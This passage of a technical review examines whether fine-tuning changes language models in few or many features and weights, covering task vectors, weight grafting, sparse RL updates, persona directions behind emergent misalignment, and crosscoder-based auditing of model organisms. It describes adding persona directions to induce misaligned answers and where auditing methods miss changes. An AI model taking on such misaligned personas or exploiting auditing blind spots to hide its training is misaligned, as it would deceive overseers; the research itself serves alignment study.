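One of the failures was the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, for which the hybrid did no better overall than the base model. The two results are compatible. The base Llama has a direction related to backtracking but does not backtrack when researchers add it, so it may have the signal without the ability to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training may instead have failed to find the right vectors.

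The successful hybrids also do not show whether the change is concentrated in a few features. They need at most 15 vectors, but the complete reasoning model runs alongside the base model and determines when to steer. On this view, training changed that timing, which could depend on one switch or on thousands of small adjustments.

### Where persona features come from

Emergent misalignment may also involve old features, since OpenAI found the toxic persona latent with an autoencoder trained on pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of text could have produced such features. In four open models, they first identified features that caused misalignment when added. Adding the strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most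 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

They then ran the models on one million web documents and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation. Some features activated most on stories about villains or on accounts of domination and abuse. Sarcasm features activated on mocking text about many subjects. Much of the top-ranked text came from blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters.

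Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature increased that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But these human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned them up and paired them with suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

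GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on them raised its misalignment rate to 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0 percent. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues offer one possible interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant. This would be a new use of an old feature, and training on text that isn't written as an assistant's answer might not cause it.

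The evidence for where the features came from is indirect. The models' training data are not public, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar public collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped create it.

### What would count as a new feature

Some methods favour the reuse view by design. Vetter and colleagues note that theirs, which relies on fixed dictionaries, can detect only changes in existing features.

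Crosscoders have the opposite problem, since they can make an old feature look new when only its trigger has changed. The model that Kumar trained to write insecure code on prompts with the year 2024 may be an example. If the base model already had a feature for insecure code, training may only have made the year 2024 trigger that feature. On those prompts the feature would be active only in the fine-tuned model, and its crosscoder latent would have a base-model decoder vector at or near zero.

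Matching features between separate dictionaries can also make old features look new. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. They trained an autoencoder on each model and counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the other model. Only 959 of about 16,000 features persisted in either copy.

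Some of this loss is probably real, since a feature that detects Python exceptions is of little use to a model trained only on Lua. But the two autoencoders would have differed even if the model had not changed. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which large autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. That work used a different matching rule, so it gives only a rough idea of how much loss to expect from an unchanged model. Horn and Elliott would need to train two autoencoders on the same model to measure that loss.

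Copying activations between models requires no dictionary. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with simple factual statements in Llama and Mistral models. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They infer that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The failures would also be expected if the post-trained model's later layers had learned to use an old signal differently.

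It would help to test whether the direction tracks the same concept on any text in the base model, and whether adding it there produces the new behaviour. If the base model uses the direction on other text and adding it produces the behaviour, training has probably given an old feature a new trigger. If the direction is active but adding it does nothing, as with backtracking, training has probably changed how later layers respond. A feature is a good candidate for being new only if the base model shows no sign of it on a wide range of text and does not respond when researchers add it.

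Even then, they might not have tried the right text. Stronger evidence would come from pre-training two models, one with and one without documents related to the feature, and then fine-tuning both. If fine-tuning creates the feature from scratch, it should appear about as quickly in both models. If fine-tuning reuses something from pre-training, the feature should appear sooner in the model pre-trained on the documents, as happened with plot twists in the story models. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run this kind of experiment on the persona features.

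## Whether changes in the weights are as concentrated as changes in the activations

A low-rank change to a weight matrix moves the activations in few directions, and a sparse change alters few weights, but neither property implies the other. A rank-one change can alter every entry of the matrix yet move the activations along only one direction, as in the earlier four-by-four example. It has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, and shifts the output for an input x by u(v·x). Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02 percent of its weights but can move the activations in any direction.

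Rank is also only an upper limit on the number of directions in which a layer's output moves, because the movement depends on the inputs. If the diagonal change adds 0.01 to each diagonal weight and every input points along (1,1,…,1), the output moves only along (1,1,…,1), even though the change has full rank. A weight change can therefore look diffuse when the activations on real text have moved in only a few directions.

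### Adding and subtracting weight differences

A simple way to study a change in the weights is to treat it as one long vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

the fine-tuned model's weights minus the pre-trained model's. They edit a model with weights θ by computing

θ_new = θ + λτ_new,

where λ is a scaling factor that they choose on held-out data. To weaken a behaviour they set τ_new = −τ, and to combine several tasks they set τ_new = τ₁ + τ₂ + … . They also form analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, they take the task vector for labelled Amazon reviews and add the difference between the vectors for unlabelled Yelp and Amazon text.

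To test negation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, after which 57 percent of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the task vector, which is the change in weights from fine-tuning, from the original model reduced that model's toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent and barely affected its ability to predict Wikipedia text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, subtracting a task's vector reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, averaged over eight tasks, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent.

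A CLIP model with two task vectors added had, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and one with all eight added had 91.2 percent.

The random control shows that the direction of the weight difference matters, but not that the difference is concentrated, because any vector is a single direction in weight space, however many weights it changes. Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still change the same weights. For example, (1,1,1,1) and (1,−1,1,−1) are perpendicular, and both change all four entries.

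According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding task vectors relies on the vectors being roughly perpendicular, and even then it can have unexpected effects because a model's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the role of this nonlinearity by replacing fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations. Accuracy after adding the task vectors fell significantly, so the method depends partly on the models' nonlinear behaviour.

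Nadaf found that addition worked badly for four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different domain. Three of the adapters each raised the probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the sum of all four did.

### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

Some earlier work asked how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write the model's weights as

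θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns z into a change to the full set of weights. They train only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90 percent of the score it gets from full fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. It needed 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions and about a hundred times as much training data. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. This count, called the intrinsic dimension, also fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a model from scratch, even though pre-training never used the later tasks. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the base model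 already has.

The 90 percent threshold is lenient for yes-or-no tasks. If full fine-tuning scores 90 percent and guessing scores 50, a model meets the threshold at 81 percent, which is just over three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

The 207 directions are also random, so they do not correspond to features, and another random set would probably do about as well. The result suggests that a pre-trained model has so many good solutions nearby that a small random subspace can come close to one. Ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights in any direction, and the experiment does not show how many directions it uses.

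### Chosen weights and random weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the important changes in a model after ordinary fine-tuning. They copy a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model and leave the rest alone, which they call grafting:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre.

Here γ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method starts with the weights that changed most, then adjusts γ by gradient descent so that the grafted model does well on the task.

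In RoBERTa-base, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 percent of the model, recovered more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. With the larger training sets, the average score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on tasks that compare two sentences. Small sets of weights chosen at random did much worse, as did weights chosen because they had changed most. When a model learned several tasks together, the sets of weights for different tasks hardly overlapped. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), which selects weights with an explicit L1 penalty, reports similar performance on twelve language tasks.

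The grafted models were better calibrated than the fine-tuned ones, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Grafting reduced the average calibration error on the two-sentence tasks from 13.2 to 3.6 percent. The other 99.99 percent of the weight changes therefore affected the model's behaviour, even though accuracy hardly depended on them.

Some of the learning may also happen during the search for γ, because Panigrahi and colleagues use the task's own loss to choose which 8,500 of the 85 million weights to copy. Specifying that choice takes about 125,000 bits. Running the same search on random weight changes of the same size would show how much the search contributes.

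A bigger limitation is that most of these experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers switched to AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for language models, they found no sparse graft that worked well. A likely reason is that plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights can move much further than the rest, while Adam makes the steps more equal. Sparse grafts worked again when the researchers added an L1 penalty on weight movement during fine-tuning. So the same task can produce a localized or a diffuse change in the weights, depending on how the model was trained.

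Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, dropped weight changes at random. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry of the weight difference to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). They could drop 90 percent of the entries without much loss of performance, and sometimes 99 percent in the largest models.

To see why this can work, suppose that 10,000 weight changes each add 1 to a neuron's input. With p = 0.9, about 1,000 remain and each now adds 10, so the total is still typically within 300 of 10,000. If a single weight change supplied all 10,000, the total would be zero nine times out of ten and 100,000 otherwise. Random dropping is therefore safe only if the effect is spread over many weights.

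DARE also works better when the changes push the output in the same direction. If each of the 10,000 changes adds or subtracts 1 at random, they mostly cancel and leave a total of around 100, which is smaller than the error of 300 from dropping. A rank-one change uvᵀ avoids this problem when the input is aligned with v, because every product vⱼxⱼ is then positive. So DARE can preserve a change along a single activation direction because that change is spread over so many weights.

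Without rescaling, DARE noticeably hurt performance when it dropped 30 or 40 percent of the weight differences. It also stopped working after continued pre-training, when the differences reached about 0.03 instead of staying within 0.002. Yu and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the model already has, but small and redundant weight changes could also add a new ability.

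*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the dropping needs to be random with respect to the product of each weight difference and the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much that difference affects performance. It need not be random with respect to the weight differences themselves.

If a chosen subset of the weight changes is enough to reproduce a behaviour, that suggests localization, and if a random subset is enough, that suggests redundancy, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose a model gives the new answer whenever a score exceeds 8, and fine-tuning makes 10 strong changes that add 1 each and 10,000 weak changes that add 0.01 each. The 10 strong changes are enough, because they give a score of 10, whereas 10 random changes would add only about 0.1 on average. A random tenth of the changes is also enough, because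 it contains on average one strong change and 1,000 weak ones, for a score of 11.

Deleting the 10 strong changes would leave a score of 100, so they are sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. An auditor who found them would have a short list of changes that reproduces the behaviour, but reversing those changes would not remove it.

### One bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every entry of the weight difference but discarded almost all information about its size. They replace each matrix of differences Δ with

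Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ),

where sign(Δ) contains only +1 and −1, and α is a single number for the whole matrix. It starts as the average absolute size of the entries. A short calibration step then adjusts it so that the model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

They compared this with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest directions of each matrix. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA (a test for common misconceptions), GSM8K (school math problems) and MT-Bench (conversations rated out of 10).

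| Version of the model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs only, before calibration | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs only, after calibration | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Rank 128, before calibration | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Rank 128, after calibration | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |

The comparison is fair in terms of storage, because the signs of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix take 16.8 million bits, the same as a rank-128 approximation that uses 16 bits per number. Liu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning produces differences of fairly high rank, which a low-rank approximation cannot capture well.

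Before calibration, the two versions scored about equally on math, and the low-rank one did better on TruthfulQA. Calibration raised one version's math score and lowered the other's, so it may account for some of the final gap. The difference in conversation quality is more consistent. Even so, the low-rank version keeps the directions that are largest in the weights, which may not be the ones that matter most for real inputs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the weight change has high rank than that the activations changed in many directions.

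### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to concentrate its changes in fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning did. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, including several trained with preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

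The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in almost every matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the changes for four models, where it averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum. Changing 5 to 30 percent of a matrix's entries can easily produce a rank this high, since the change in the diagonal example has full rank with only 0.02 percent of the entries changed.

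The researchers then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better. In one, 94.0 percent of the weights matched the original to within 0.00001, and in the other, 90.5 percent did. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this may mean little because the learning rate never exceeded 0.0000005. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight would need at least about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

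In two runs with different random seeds, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text similar to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model barely changed the sparsity. Later measurements contradict their suggestion that most weights were never updated during training.

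### How rounding hides small changes

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the size of the number. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. With a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share fell from 96 to 72 percent in one model and from 81 to 52 percent in another.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights, including only those whose stored values were identical before and after training. In a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19 percent. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but some of the sparsity in the earlier count had come from its tolerance for small changes.

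Much of the rest comes from the number format. During training, the optimizer usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a model with 30 billion parameters, more than 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights changed between updates, but less than 1 percent of the bfloat16 weights did.

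A change shows up in bfloat16 only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. With a typical learning rate of 0.000003, it takes Adam about 26 steps in the same direction to move the weight that far. If the steps go up and down at random, it takes nearly 700, because the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Many weights can therefore look unchanged in bfloat16 even after hundreds of steps have moved them.

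Two further results support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference in sparsity between them.

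Rounding can also raise the rank of a change. For example, a change with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) has rank one. If rounding sets every entry below 0.4 to zero, the rows become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), which are no longer multiples of each other, so the rank is now two. A dense, low-rank change can therefore look sparse and full-rank in the stored weights, which is the pattern Mukherjee and colleagues found. The true changes could have had low rank, though this example doesn't show that they did.

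Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They propose three "gates": reinforcement learning takes small steps because it trains on the model's own outputs, the structure of the pre-trained weights steers those steps away from the strongest directions in each matrix, and rounding then hides the smallest changes. They show that the strongest directions shift much less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, and that five separate runs from one model changed many of the same weights. When they rotated some layers' weights without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

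The overlap and rotation results could also come from rounding. A small weight needs only a small change to cross the rounding threshold, so runs that start from the same model should visibly change the same small weights. Rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small, so the overlap should disappear whether or not the model's structure influences the updates. Zhu and colleagues found that the visible changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. Repeating the rotation test with 32-bit weights and comparing the sizes of the changes would help separate the two explanations.

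Reinforcement learning does not seem to need many directions, whatever the rank of the stored changes. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-1 LoRA adapters can match full training. Similarly, a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

The sparsity of the weight change is also a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. Neither the sparsity nor the rank of the update predicted forgetting consistently. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task was a much better predictor, explaining 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in their language models.

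### A persona subspace that weight edits miss

Nadaf's July 2026 study tested the same few directions in the activations and in the weights. It used the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B and extracted the directions before any misalignment training. The model first generated an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the same answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker.

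From these differences, Nadaf took the four leading directions in each of four domains, including code and sports. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with 0.08 percent for random ones. About 82 percent of the shared part lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from the activations on every forward pass. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0 percent, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. When a random subspace of the same dimension was removed instead, the share was 27.5 percent. This control is imperfect because the random subspace probably carried less of the model's activity.

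Conversely, adding the directions to the original model made it misaligned. As the strength increased, the model gave misaligned answers 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent of the time, and nearly all its responses were still coherent. At the highest of these strengths, it was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

Removing the persona directions from the weight gradients instead had no such effect in Nadaf's experiment. This stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along them. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction, and the model still learned most of the narrow task.

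Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along a direction without changing the weights along that direction. Suppose the second layer of a two-layer model already writes along a persona direction u whenever its input contains a signal a, which is perpendicular to u. If fine-tuning teaches the first layer to write more of a, the activations after the second layer move along u, although no weight update has a component along u. Removing u from the activations blocks this effect, but removing it from the gradients changes nothing because they have no u component. Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity in a similar way, by changing the inputs to the toxic neurons.

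The test does not exactly match the activation experiment, because Nadaf trained only two types of matrix in each layer instead of seven. In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions. The model then gave misaligned answers 11.5 percent of the time and learned the narrow task less well. Writing directly along these directions can apparently cause some misalignment, but ordinary training does not depend on it.

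Editing the weights after training failed as well. Nadaf tried three edits:

- One tried to separate a general disposition to behave badly from the ability to portray a bad character, and then remove only the disposition. The ability fell more than the disposition did.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight change of each of three published misaligned models. This component made up only 0.3 percent of the change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
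- A third removed the persona directions from what the matrices could write. Injecting the directions brought the misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97 percent of them lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

The three failures are not independent, because all the edits translated the activation directions into weights in the same way. The result overlapped with the misalignment direction in the weights about as little as expected by chance. So this obvious translation does not work, but another might.

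The weight changes may be concentrated somewhere else. Nadaf used the updates of the published misaligned models to build a set of eight weight directions called the write core. A fine-tune's own update was about a hundred times more concentrated in these directions than expected by chance. Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because Nadaf built the core from such updates.

Preventing training from changing a model's weights along the write core reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as the same restriction on random directions. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, and the model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Nadaf interprets the write core and the persona subspace as two sides of one structure, but neither measured how much they overlap nor edited the write core after training.

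The successful activation experiment also had a serious drawback, because the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score uses the same alignment ratings as the test for broad misalignment, so anything that improved all the answers would lower both scores. The projection may have removed something specific to misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

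All of these results come from one model, trained with LoRA. The directions come from a chat model, so they do not show whether pre-training or later chat training created the persona structure. Nadaf suggests extracting them again from the original pre-trained model to help answer that question.

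## Whether the answer depends on how the two models came to differ

Most of the evidence for a concentrated change comes from narrow fine-tuning, while most of the evidence for a diffuse one comes from ordinary chat training, so each view could be right about a different kind of training. Models trained separately from the start might differ in more ways than fine-tuning produces.

This idea is hard to test because researchers have mostly used a different tool for each case, and the tool affects how concentrated the differences appear. Averaging all the differences into one vector gives a single direction, while a method that reserves thousands of latents for differences will tend to fill them.

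### Reading the training topic from five tokens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice about baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment, and six had learned a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

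The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each organism and the model it came from. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.

They interpreted the averages with Patchscope, which turns a vector into words. The prompt repeats a few words in a pattern such as "man → man" and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the activation at the placeholder with the scaled average difference and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Words from the prompt can leak into the predictions, so they used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly for all of them. For the cat-loving model, the ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, a judge model rated 20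 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens as relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and type of organism.

They also steered each organism by adding the average difference at every token, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. When they prompted the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". The other organisms' steered answers closely resembled their fine-tuning data.

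An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to work out the purpose of each organism's training. It could also send a few prompts to both models. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and higher scores required specific details. The table compares this agent with one that could only chat with the models.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
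|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder, Slocum and colleagues summarise this as more than twice the performance on the broad objective and over 30 times the performance on details. The second ratio is unreliable because it depends on very few successes. The chat-only agent's 1 percent probably refers to one or two of the 165 individual runs, since one organism out of 33 would be 3 percent. One or two more successes would have halved the ratio. The advantage on the broad objective is much more reliable.

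### What an average difference can show

The researchers found a constant shift that is present whatever the text is about, but the full change may also include other directions. The method produces a single vector for each position, however many features have changed, and averaging removes whatever varies between texts. For example, if the difference is (2,1) on half of the samples and (2,−1) on the other half, the average is (2,0), so the second coordinate disappears even though it changed on every sample.

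This shift is strong enough to be read even when the comparison includes a much larger change. For ten of the false-fact organisms, the researchers used the pretrained version of the chat model as the baseline instead of the chat model itself, so the difference also included everything chat training had done. The agent did about as well as before. The shift also continued past the first five tokens, although later positions generally contained less information.

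Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the shift while the fine-tuned model was running. They replaced the part of its activation along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft,

where P projects a vector onto the average difference and I leaves it unchanged. For example, if the average difference points along the first axis, h_base = (1,2) and h_ft = (3,4), the new activation is (1,4).

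Replacing the direction of this shift made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested, so the shift helps the model there. On ordinary text, replacing it improved predictions in a Qwen and a Llama model, as overfitting would imply. In Gemma 3 1B it made them slightly worse, but so did replacing control directions, so that result is hard to interpret. The control directions were differences between activations at randomly chosen tokens. The researchers preferred these to random vectors, which might have had no effect simply because the model doesn't use them.

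### How unrelated data weakens the trace

If uniform training data causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 samples made the trace much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged above 2, and with 80,000, steering made the answers barely more similar to the fine-tuning data.

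Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace after the smallest addition to the training data, but it also learned the false facts less well. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of what they had learned. So a model can acquire a similar false belief with either a strong or a faint trace, depending on what else is in the training data. The facts taught stayed the same, which supports the idea that the kind of training matters.

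The change produced by the mixed data could still lie along a single direction. Mixed data rewards a model for representing cakes only when the text is about cakes, so the change could average almost to zero on unrelated text. Repeating the comparison on text about the false facts would help to show whether the change lies along one direction or is spread across many features.

The method found no clear trace of chat training in three pairs of base and chat models. It found a faint trace of training in versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an image-and-text model, that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. On those models, an agent that saw only the activation differences did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts, but it lost most of this advantage when it could also ask five questions. The questions may not have helped because the agent could not send images.

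Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistic substitutes for models that acquire a behaviour during ordinary training. A tool that works on these organisms may be detecting a side effect of their uniform training data. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the intended property. They expect realistic training on varied data to leave weaker, more distributed signals.

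The chat result only weakly supports that expectation. The test used ordinary text without a chat template, but much of the change in Gemma's chat version is at the template tokens. A large, concentrated change at those tokens would not show up.

### Why ordinary crosscoders miss narrow changes

A dictionary can represent changes that an average cancels out, because each latent can fire on some texts and not others. But Kassem and colleagues examined ten narrowly trained models and found that ordinary crosscoders missed the trained behaviour in at least half of them. They attribute this to the crosscoders' bias towards shared latents.

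Suppose a common feature has strength 10 in both models and fine-tuning adds a shift of size 1 to one of them. On a token where both are present, omitting the common feature adds 10² + 10² = 200 to the squared error, and omitting the shift adds 1. If the crosscoder can use only one latent on that token, it will use the one for the common feature.

Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for the difference between the two activations, Δ = h_ft − h_base:

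L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

W_ft and W_base contain each model's decoder vectors, and z_Δ contains the strengths of the non-shared latents. In the example, the common feature cancels and only the shift of 1 remains to be explained. One fifth of the dictionary's latents are shared and cannot contribute to this term. They have a separate, higher limit on how many can be active at once, so activating them does not reduce the number of non-shared latents that can be active.

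The training text also emphasises differences. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to activate what that model learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompt is unrelated.

It is unclear how much the delta loss contributes, because its weight in the total loss is only 0.005. If the two losses are on the same scale, it raises the penalty for missing the shift in the example from 1 to 1.005. The reserved latents and the special text may matter more. The researchers tested different dictionary sizes and tried leaving out the fine-tuning data, but these tests do not isolate the effect of the delta loss.

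### One or two latents, or the top three

The ten models were of the same four kinds as the 33 described above. For each, Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the three most specific to the fine-tuned model.

One latent dominated in each of the two false-fact models. With this latent added, the base model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. The guessing-game model had two notable latents, one that made it more cautious and one that made it talk in riddles. The models with emergent misalignment also had two, one for harmful answers and one for refusals. In the cat-loving model, the effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent, and steering the base model made it talk more about animals in general.

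The researchers write that the effects are "typically concentrated in one or two dominant latents". They give this as a reason for examining only three latents, so it is partly an assumption of their method, which could not have identified more than three.

Some of their results do support the claim. In most of the models, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on the behaviour. Latents from outside the extreme end of the ranking had no effect. If the behaviour depended equally on dozens of latents, the second and third should usually have had some influence. This evidence is stronger the more lower-ranked latents the researchers tried.

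The ranking also favors some kinds of change over others. A feature that becomes slightly stronger after fine-tuning has decoders of nearly equal length, so it ranks low. Thousands of such changes could exist without any reaching the top three.

The number also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues increased it from about 18,000 latents to 114,000, they found around six latents that could steer the model towards distinct harmful behaviours. They suggest that the smaller dictionary had combined these behaviours in one or two latents. Six is still very few, but examining only the top three would have missed about half of them.

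As a control, they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared specific to either copy. This shows that the method does not produce false differences between identical models. A more demanding control would use a broadly fine-tuned model, to test whether the top three latents also seem to explain a change that should be spread across many features. Testing model organisms trained on mixed data would also help, since uniform data may have made the change unusually concentrated.

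### Comparing models from different developers

Two models from different developers differ in pre-training, later training and often architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

Comparing the models' activations first required matching their tokens. If "1989" is one token in one model but two in the other, "198" and "9", the method extends the shorter piece until the texts agree, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for about 99 percent of the texts checked.

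Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. Five percent of the latents belong only to model A, 5 percent only to model B, and the rest are shared. The reconstructions are

x̂_A = Σ f_i d_i^A over A's latents and the shared ones,

x̂_B = Σ f_i d_i^B over B's latents and the shared ones,

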